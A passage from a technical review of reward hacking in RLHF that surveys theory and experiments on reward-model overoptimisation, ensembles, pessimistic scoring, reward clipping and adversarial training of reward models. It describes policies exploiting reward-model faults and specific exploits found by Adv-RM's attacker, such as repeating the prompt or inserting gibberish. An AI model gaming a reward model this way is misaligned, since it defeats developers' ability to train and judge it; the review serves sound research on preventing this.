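More data and lower loss do not necessarily remove the dangerous errors. If the reward model overrates one in a billion training answers by 1,000 points, that adds only a millionth of a point to its average error. The reward model looks almost perfect, but a policy trained for long enough may give that answer every time. Lukas calls this an error–regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a post about a 2025 paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable gold reward.

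The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. If the distribution gives every possible answer some probability, a small enough average error guarantees this. But the allowable error depends on the probability of the rarest answer, and language has so many possible answers that this error is too small to achieve in practice. For any fixed level of error, the distribution is unsafe if some bad policy mostly gives answers that the data rarely include.

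The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The paper proves that ordinary RLHF is unsafe in this sense if, for every prompt, there is at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Its example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could learn to penalise harmful answers in ordinary text but still reward this version, and the error would barely affect its training loss. Adding such answers to the training data would cover only one of many styles. If there are enough bad policies whose answers don't overlap, no data distribution is safe.

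These are worst-case results, in which a distribution counts as unsafe if a single badly behaved reward model is possible, even one that no realistic training process would produce. Neural networks often generalise much better than the worst case, and a reward model that has seen harmful answers in many styles may well recognise one in a new style. The theorem therefore shows that low training error is not a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that a given run will fail.

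A rarer error does take longer to reach. If the starting policy gives answers of a certain kind with probability $q$, a policy that gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, has a KL distance of $\ln(1/q)$ from the starting policy. That distance is about 21 for answers with a probability of one in a billion and about 28 for one in a trillion, so making an error a thousand times rarer adds only about 7.

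Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found the same logarithm for training time. They studied a simplified policy with one prompt and exact updates, and compared training on the gold reward with training on a proxy that was wrong only for a set of rare answers. They proved that the two policies stay close until a time that grows with the logarithm of $1/q$, where $q$ is the initial probability that the policy gives an answer in that set. After that time the guarantee no longer holds, but harm may come much later or not at all.

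Their analysis also finds that an error does little harm if it leaves a bad answer's score below the policy's current average, because the policy generally learns to give an answer more often only if it scores above that average. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because a policy that is already likely to give that answer may otherwise keep giving it for a long time before finding a better one.

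Shang and colleagues used this to design a measure of accuracy that excludes rankings unlikely to affect training. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and checked how well the measure predicted the increase in gold reward. It usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the increase stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory has not yet given developers a reliable way to choose a reward model.

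### Proxies that cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that it is nearly impossible for an imperfect reward model to be unhackable under a strict definition. A proxy is hackable by this definition if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the gold reward, even if training would never move between them.

Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be hackable. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer gets a gold reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2. A policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward.

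Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable whenever the policies under consideration include an open set, which roughly means some policy and every small variation of it. A non-constant proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the gold reward does. For a single prompt, it would have to equal the gold reward up to a change of scale and an added constant. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the conflict, because those also include an open set.

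For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding a condition that excludes some special cases. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a policy has a finite set, but the theorem gives no way to find the proxy without knowing the gold reward. Language model training falls between the finite case and the case where the policies contain an open set. It can make endless small adjustments, but a model has far too few weights to represent every possible distribution over texts, so the policies it can reach need not contain an open set.

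The definition is also stricter than a long run requires. In the three-answer example, the covariance between proxy and gold reward is never negative, so the idealised run improves all the way to the best answer. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. They still recommend limiting either the optimisation or the set of possible policies.

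*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the gold reward on the starting policy's behaviour is hackable only if fully optimising it lowers gold reward below its starting level. The reward model that reverses the best tenth of answers is therefore not hackable, since gold reward rises from 50% to 90% by the end. But it still has a turning point, so meeting this definition doesn't mean a developer should keep training.

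### What an indefinite run would need

Ranking the top answers correctly is enough when equally good answers get equal scores, but real reward models also need a limit on how badly they can misjudge unfamiliar answers. Suppose the proxy reward is within $\delta$ of the gold reward on every answer the policy can reach. Then, as long as training keeps raising the average proxy reward, the average gold reward can never fall more than $2\delta$ below any earlier level. If $\delta$ is a tenth of a standard deviation, gaming can lower the average gold reward by at most a fifth of a standard deviation, however long the run.

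The limit on error has to be small to be useful. A developer can easily force all scores to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out infinite rewards, but a terrible answer could still score 1. The limit must also hold for answers that are almost absent from the training data, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that. None of these results shows how to train or verify such a reward model for open-ended language. Making errors rarer is easier, but it only delays the turning point, and the delay grows slowly.

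A run that is safe to continue may also stop being worth the cost. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a ceiling on the gain in gold reward that applies however the developer fits the reward model to its comparisons. It assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so the data reveal nothing about answers outside the comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of $K$, the gain in standard deviations is at most:

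$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if $p$ is 1, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations, and three million allow at most 5.6. These figures are not forecasts, because real reward models learn patterns that carry over to new answers. The gain a long run can achieve depends on how far those patterns hold.

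## Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

A reward model scores every answer, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the score doesn't show how reliable it is. Developers can judge this by training several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and comparing their scores. The models should agree on familiar answers, because they were all fitted to similar comparisons, but may differ on unfamiliar ones, where the data don't settle the score. If answers the models disagree on earn little reward, training no longer pushes the policy towards them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this pessimism: the less certain the reward model is, the lower the reward that training should use.

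### Combining the scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A is decent and gets 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Answer B is worse, but it happens to exploit a fault in one of the models, and it gets 4.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The usual rules for combining the scores give these results:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.50 |
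| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.86 | −0.06 |

The mean favours B, because one large error is still large after division by five. Under the minimum, a bad answer gets a high score only if all five models overrate it, but a good answer scores too low if just one model underrates it. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the mean is a compromise, and the developer chooses the multiple.

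*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives this kind of penalty a theoretical basis. It treats the reward as a probability distribution instead of a single number, and one of its derivations replaces that distribution with a pessimistic one, which has a lower average but stays close to the original in KL divergence. If the original distribution is normal, the standard form of this calculation gives exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

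The minimum and the median also require all the models to use the same zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set. One model might score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that model's score, and the other four would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Helping or Herding?*, a study from Google, by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

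### Flipped labels, best-of-n and PPO

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer. The researchers repeated the experiments with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human raters.

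The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL distance of about 8.4. Gold reward never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, with or without flipped labels. Under the mean, it didn't decline with clean labels, but with flipped labels it peaked and then fell. At 12,500 samples, the ensembles' gold reward was about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with flipped labels. These gaps are measured at the ends of the curves, so they combine a higher peak with an avoided decline. With flipped labels, the answers chosen by the minimum and by the mean each beat a single model's choice on only about 58% of prompts.

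The PPO results were weaker. In runs of 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced the decline in gold reward but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline within the range tested, without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid the decline, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

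The researchers extended the runs with flipped labels and the small penalty to 10,000 steps, and gold reward stayed close to its best level. They concluded that their ensembles remove the need for early stopping. However, a policy that has settled under a KL penalty can train for thousands more steps without changing much. The extra 7,000 steps did no harm in this experiment, but they brought little benefit.

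The variance penalty seems to have helped by keeping the policy largely to answers on which the ensemble members agreed. With flipped labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% under the penalty.

The study also found that a developer can't pick the most robust member in advance. Among the reward models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons showed no decline under best-of-n, while some with lower losses showed one. Most of the benefit of ensembling came from the first few members. A fourth member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

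### Why pretraining seeds matter

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. Eisenstein and colleagues studied the source of those differences by pretraining five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which also determined which part of the pretraining data each one saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

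These reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 sampled answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, and this persisted as the models got larger.

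The likely reason is that a reward model's internal features come mostly from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly determines how those features count towards the score. If the features don't distinguish a thorough answer from a padded one, five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model will probably share that blind spot. This also weakens the check by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of their data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the gap between the two models' scores may understate the gaming, because both came from the same pretrained model.

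Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the answers chosen by the largest reward models beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with different fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with small reward models on the summaries. This fits the earlier finding that the mean failed when small models trained on flipped labels, since caution helps most when individual scores are noisy.

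In the RL experiments, gold reward fell most often with single reward models, less often with fine-tuning ensembles and least often with pretraining ensembles, where it fell only with the smallest reward models. Pretraining ensembles achieved a higher gold reward at a given KL distance. So they raised the peak gold reward and moved the point where it starts to fall to greater KL distances, often beyond the range tested. The results don't show how many extra training steps this allows, because the researchers trained each policy roughly to convergence and varied the strength of the KL penalty rather than the number of steps.

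The gold model in these comparisons was a larger T5 trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their faults. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model from Google, as the judge, they found more cases where further optimisation made the answers worse.

Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model five times just to build an ensemble. They might get similar variety more cheaply by starting from base models that different organisations have already trained, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test that.

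### Cheaper ensembles

Every member of a full ensemble has to score each answer and stay in memory throughout the run. Averaging the members' weights is one way to avoid this. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model and averages their parameters into a single reward model, which takes no more compute or memory to run than an ordinary one. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on another reward model design, describes weight averaging as smoothing the reward and making it more stable on unfamiliar answers.

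Averaging the members' weights would give exactly the same result as averaging their scores if the members differed only in their final linear layer. In practice they differ throughout, so the match is only approximate. The merged model returns a single score, so a developer can't see how much the members disagreed, take the minimum or subtract a penalty for disagreement. The members must also share a pretrained model, which rules out the variety that helped most in the Google experiments. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) counts WARM among the ensemble methods that slow gaming without preventing it, which would mean that WARM delays the turning point.

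Another approach is an ensemble whose members share every layer except the last. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, built a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three separate scoring layers (heads) and used the lowest of the three scores. They compared it with a single reward model and a full ensemble of three, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. They ran PPO for 15 epochs to give gaming plenty of time to appear, and averaged the results over three seeds.

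With the single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model reduced this fall and reached about the same final gold reward as the full ensemble. It also needed only one epoch of reward model training, while each member of the full ensemble needed three. Ahmed and colleagues present these results as curves without estimating where each one peaks, so the results are better evidence of a milder decline than of a delay of any particular length.

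Three heads on the same network differ enough to help, which is somewhat surprising, and other evidence is less favourable. Ahmed and colleagues note that in earlier work by Gleave and Irving, disagreement between heads was only weakly related to actual error on summaries. They suggest their own more varied instructions may explain the difference. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented gaming better than separate heads. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices throughout the network, so the ensemble's members can differ in more than the last layer.

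A developer with memory for one 7-billion-parameter reward model could instead use an ensemble of about three models half that size or less, but each would be less accurate. In two later studies that kept total size roughly equal, ensembles often performed worse than a single larger model.

### A confidence region around one reward model

One of those studies, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. The last layer turns an answer into a list of numbers, $e$, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The method, AdvPO, measures how well the training data cover the embedding of a new answer:

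$$U = \sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

The sum runs over all the answers in the reward model's training data. Suppose an embedding has two features, and that $M$ has 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the training answers show the first feature far more strongly than the second. A new answer with only the first feature, at a strength of 1, has an uncertainty of 0.01, while one with only the second feature, at the same strength, has an uncertainty of 0.1. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of these features, then with high probability the error in the score is at most a constant times $U$.

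AdvPO does not penalise each answer separately. It considers every set of last-layer weights $\phi$ within a confidence region $C$ around the trained ones, finds the set that makes the current policy look worst compared with some reference answers, and trains against that:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\phi \in C}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

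Here $y_{\text{ref}}$ is any acceptable answer, such as one written by a person. Including it keeps the method from becoming too cautious, because the policy can still gain by moving in directions that improve on the reference. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method is less conservative than penalising each answer by its own uncertainty, given the same confidence interval.

In experiments with gold models, gold reward under ordinary PPO peaked and then fell on both dialogue and Reddit summaries. With AdvPO, gold reward stayed high while the policy remained at a small KL distance from its starting point. AdvPO prevented the decline in these runs, but partly by limiting how far the policy moved, much as well-timed early stopping would.

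The researchers then used reward models trained on human preferences and compared the resulting policies. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, and people settled the unclear cases. On 100 summary prompts, AdvPO beat PPO 75% of the time and lost 18%. Part of this lead came from the reference answers AdvPO used. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, and without them it led ordinary PPO by only 6 points. That small lead is hard to reconcile with two other results. AdvPO without references did better than a simple per-answer penalty, yet the penalty led PPO by about 44 points. With only 100 prompts, differences of a few points mean little.

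The study's ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each did badly. The other methods used a single reward model with 7 billion. On the summaries, disagreement among the ensemble's members did not rise steadily as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew, whereas AdvPO's measure did. With the per-answer penalty, the single model's uncertainty estimate won 65.3% of comparisons against the ensemble and lost 26.5%. Because the ensemble had only three small members, these results are better evidence about ensembles of that kind than about ensembles in general.

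### Training without a KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{best of } n)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{reference})\big]}_{\text{apparent gain from optimising}} \;+\; c\cdot \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(r)}_{\text{loss on the comparisons}}$$

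Each step takes the answer that the current reward model scores highest among $n$ samples, usually 64 in the experiments. Fine-tuning then lowers the scores of these answers relative to the reference answers. The second term, with weight $c$, keeps the reward model consistent with human preferences. Lowering a high score that the comparisons support increases the loss, so those scores should mostly stay high, while high scores with no support in the data fall.

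The researchers used 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger language model judged the results against summaries written by people. They ran PPO with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL distance with penalty | Win rate without penalty | KL distance without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

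Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward model moved far from its starting point and still wrote summaries as good as the best in the table. For that reward model, the penalty did more harm than good. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers can drop the penalty if the reward model is pessimistic enough.

The distance of 114 is notable because the reward model had trained only against best-of-64, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 3.2. Distances under best-of-n and PPO aren't directly comparable, but PPO clearly searched further than best-of-64 does. The accompanying theorem covers only best-of-n policies, not PPO, and guarantees a result about as good as any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover well.

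On these summaries, the new method beat the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty by only 0.6 points. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it scored 98.3 against 91.8 on the researchers' measure of positive sentiment. These results show that pessimism prevented a collapse and, on the reviews, led to a better result. But the study reports quality only for the final policies, not during training, so quality may have started to fall before the run ended, or might do so only with longer training.

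### Whether an update points the right way

Many recent RL algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt and compare each score with the group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error that changes the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model's last-layer weights would have to change to flip each sign:

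$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $h$ is the answer's embedding and $\bar h$ is the group's average embedding. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error it guards against. Suppose one answer has an advantage of 1.0 and its embedding is 2 units from the average, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. Another has an advantage of 1.5, but its embedding is 10 units from the average, so $\Delta$ is 0.15. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −0.5. Training then makes the second answer less likely, even though it had the higher score.

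The researchers set $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the answers, 40% in one set of experiments, have their updates reversed. Reversing that many is drastic, but a small change in the reward model would have reversed those updates anyway.

Ono and colleagues compared the method with ordinary RL, AdvPO and a three-model ensemble with a variance penalty. They used smaller models in the ensemble so that its total size matched that of the single reward model. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's answers to reference answers. Some of the ensemble and AdvPO figures come from a single run.

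| Policy and task | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Ensemble | AdvPO | Sign-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
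| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary RL on all four summary tests. On the instructions, where ordinary RL made the policy worse, the ensemble roughly preserved its starting quality. The sign-based method gained most where the reward model was weakest, and its lead shrank when the reward model had more training data. It barely increased the time per step.

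For the smallest policy, the study also compared the methods throughout training. Under ordinary RL, gold reward peaked at a KL distance of about 100 and then fell. The sign-based method finished above that peak, so even perfectly timed early stopping of ordinary RL would not have matched it. This is good evidence that the method reaches a higher peak. It also avoided the collapse at KL penalties of 0.005 and 0.01, but both methods collapsed at 0.001. The researchers used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which a real project could not do.

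The collapse at a very small penalty seems to conflict with PET's success without one. The two methods use different information, which may explain the difference. PET changes the scores of answers that an optimiser has picked, while the sign-based method leaves the reward model unchanged and reweights the updates it produces. No experiment has yet compared them directly.

### A cap on the score

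A precaution that takes much less compute is to clip the reward, so that any score above some limit counts as the limit. This requires no extra model or estimate of uncertainty. It also helps with a problem that Ono and colleagues acknowledge in their method, where one hugely overrated answer raises the group's average and can flip the signs of the other answers' advantages. Suppose four answers score 1, 0.5, 0 and 10, and the last exploits a fault. The average is 2.875, so training makes even the best of the other three less likely. With a cap of 2, the average falls to 0.875 and that answer has a small positive advantage. The exploit still has the largest advantage, but it is 1.1 instead of 7.1.

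Clipping limits how much the policy can gain from an error, but it never puts a bad answer below a good one. In the earlier example with five reward models, capping their mean score at 1.2 would still leave B ahead of A. Clipping also gives all answers above the cap the same score, but a long run depends on distinctions among the best answers. If scores follow a normal distribution and the cap is two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of the starting policy's answers exceed it. A policy could give only such answers at a KL distance of 3.8, and training beyond that point could not raise its reward.

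A cap on the reward therefore reduces the damage from gaming but, like a stopping rule, may end useful training early. The main comparisons in the studies of ensembles and pessimistic scoring don't include a cap, so it isn't clear how much of these methods' benefit a developer could get just by clipping the reward.

### Errors that every member shares

The main objection to ensembles is that reward models trained on the same data learn the same mistakes. Suppose all five models in the earlier example overrate a padded answer and score it between 1.9 and 2.1. Its mean score is 2.0, its minimum is 1.9 and its variance is almost zero, so it scores higher than the decent answer under every rule.

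Eisenstein and colleagues found five examples of this in policies trained against their pretraining ensembles, the most varied kind they had. An assistant trained to be helpful came to write roughly half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Policies trained on preferences between summaries wrote summaries twice as long, and the longest sequence of text they shared with the source also doubled. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. In each case, the ensemble's individual members rewarded the same habit as the ensemble.

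The researchers did not ask people to rate these changes, so some longer summaries may have been better. But the policies were writing summaries very different from any the raters had seen. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training made length and copying dominant features of the summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles generalise. An ensemble's members tend to differ on close calls, where small differences in training matter, but far from the training data they may all extend the same trend and give similar scores with high confidence. Pessimistic methods that use a single reward model have a similar weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that AdvPO, for instance, accounts for uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons but not for faults in the features that the reward model inherited from pretraining. If the data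 consistently favour length, a longer answer will have a high score, low uncertainty and an advantage whose sign is hard to flip.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point formally. If the members' errors average out to zero, then as the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one the gold reward would have produced. If the members share a bias, it instead approaches the policy that is best under the biased reward. To illustrate, suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1. With five members, the standard deviation of the average score's error is 0.45 if the errors are independent and 0.77 if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding members cannot bring it below 0.71.

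Even when members disagree, the disagreement doesn't always indicate a bad answer. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which answers people should label next, and this worked no better than choosing at random. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on a gold model's labels and compared their disagreement with the gold reward on two sets of answers. On ordinary answers from the starting policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On answers from a second policy, trained to exploit one of the reward models, the correlation was −0.70.

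A constant penalty on disagreement may therefore add noise early in a run, when the policy's answers are still ordinary, and become useful only once the policy starts finding exploits. If so, a penalty that applies only above some threshold would be a better fit. The early noise might also help explain why the ensemble did worse than ordinary RL on the summary tests, though the small size of its members is at least as likely a cause.

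The −0.70 correlation probably overstates how well plain disagreement would work. Bukharin and colleagues define disagreement as the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's, and they used multiples between 8 and 12 in their attacks. A high value therefore mostly means that the second model gave the answer a low score. The correlation partly shows that a second reward model can recognise answers that fool the first. This is useful, but it requires that the second model not share the first's fault. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by disagreement can miss bad answers that all the reward models overrate.

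## Training reward models on attacks against them

Adversarial training tries to remove a reward model's errors before RLHF begins, whereas ensembles and pessimistic scoring mostly leave the errors in place and steer the policy away from them. Developers search for bad answers that the reward model scores highly, add them to its training data as examples to reject, and train it again. PET does a mild version of this, using the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers. For Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues trained a separate language model to find the bad answers. They also measured how much longer RLHF could run afterwards, so their work is an unusually direct test of whether a more robust reward model allows longer training.

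### How Adv-RM finds its attacks

The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and trains by reinforcement learning. It needs two reward models: the target, $R_1$, and a second one, $R_2$. Both use a scale on which scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the attacker earns:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

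The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to that prompt. $C$ is a large constant, so an answer that scores below the threshold gets a very low reward. Because $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12, a low score from the second model raises the reward far more than a high score from the target. If $\lambda$ is 10, an answer that scores 2 with both reward models gets a reward of −18, while one that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second model gets 20.5. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the second model scores very badly but the target still scores above average.

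A filter then removes the failed attempts. It keeps an answer only if the target's score is above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. If $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is normally distributed for ordinary answers, only about one in 40 of them would pass the second test.

The researchers paired each remaining attack with an ordinary answer that the target scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as the better one. They didn't check these labels, because attacks succeeded so often that most should be correct. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged set. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process, stopping after two rounds because the attacker no longer succeeded.

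Both parts of the attacker's reward were necessary. In 93% of attacks in a test with a gold model, the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. This fell to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

The researchers also attacked three much larger reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a common accuracy test. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one and the judge disagreed. Four human raters judged 50 examples for each method. For comparison, the last column shows policies trained against the reward model for three times the training length that gave the best results.

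| Reward model | Adv-RM, human raters | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Over-trained policy, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. Skywork gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron 340B overrated text without punctuation.

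People confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. An experiment that used Llama 405B as its gold-standard judge could therefore miss gaming that people would notice, and place the turning point too late.

### Three times as many steps

For the RLHF experiments, Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models and used them to train policies of the same size. In one set of experiments, Llama-Nemotron 70B supplied both the preference labels and the gold reward. In the other, the reward models learned from human preferences, and judge models scored the policies on 128 new prompts.

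The headline claim is that RLHF could run for three times as many steps without the policy gaming the reward model. In the experiments with human preferences, the policy stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. This is a looser standard than the turning point, where quality starts to fall, because a policy can decline for some time and still be better than its starting model.

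Ordinary training peaked at about 50 steps with the gold model and about 80 with human preferences. These figures follow from the paper's appendix, which reports that the over-trained policies ran for three times the best number of steps, or 150 and 240 steps respectively. If the full threefold gain applied to the turning point, it would move from 80 steps to 240.

Even 240 steps is a short run. With at most 256 answers per step, it uses no more than about 61,000 answers, or 3% of the two million in the main runs by Ziegler and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the models and learning rates were different, but the experiment doesn't show that a model could train on two million answers without gaming the reward model.

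The longer run also brought little extra quality. Bukharin and colleagues report that, with the gold model, Adv-RM improved the policy's best performance only slightly and mainly made training more stable. If the retrained reward model had only lowered $\beta$, the OpenAI formula would predict a larger gain. In the earlier worked example, lowering $\beta$ enough to triple the number of steps to the peak would raise the peak gold reward from 1.79 to about 3.7.

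The small gain fits better with a gentler decline after the peak. It would also fit a policy that moved more slowly away from its starting point, which we can't rule out because the researchers report the extension in steps, not KL distance. Either way, Adv-RM would do little for a developer who can already stop training at the right moment.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the longer runs. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, groups of five identical runs typically differed by about a quarter in when hacking began. Single runs can differ more, but a factor of two or three is a large effect. Adv-RM also did at least as well as two kinds of ensemble in tests with a gold model. With human preferences, it gave the most stable training of all the methods, ahead of RRM, a simpler way of adding training pairs.

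Adv-RM takes much more computing than ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF took 224 hours on A100 chips, 32 to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 224 hours, because the attacker needs a full reinforcement learning run and the reward model has to train again. Two rounds bring the total to 672 hours. Adversarial training is most useful when developers have no trustworthy measure of quality. If they had one, they could instead use the same computing for three ordinary runs and keep the best policy.

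Adding more attacks helps only up to a point. The final policy was best with around 1,000 added pairs and got worse with more. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacks because they are too similar to each other. A third round of attacks brought almost no further improvement. At the best setting, the reward model lost no ordinary accuracy, scoring 84.0 on RewardBench against 83.3 for conventional training.

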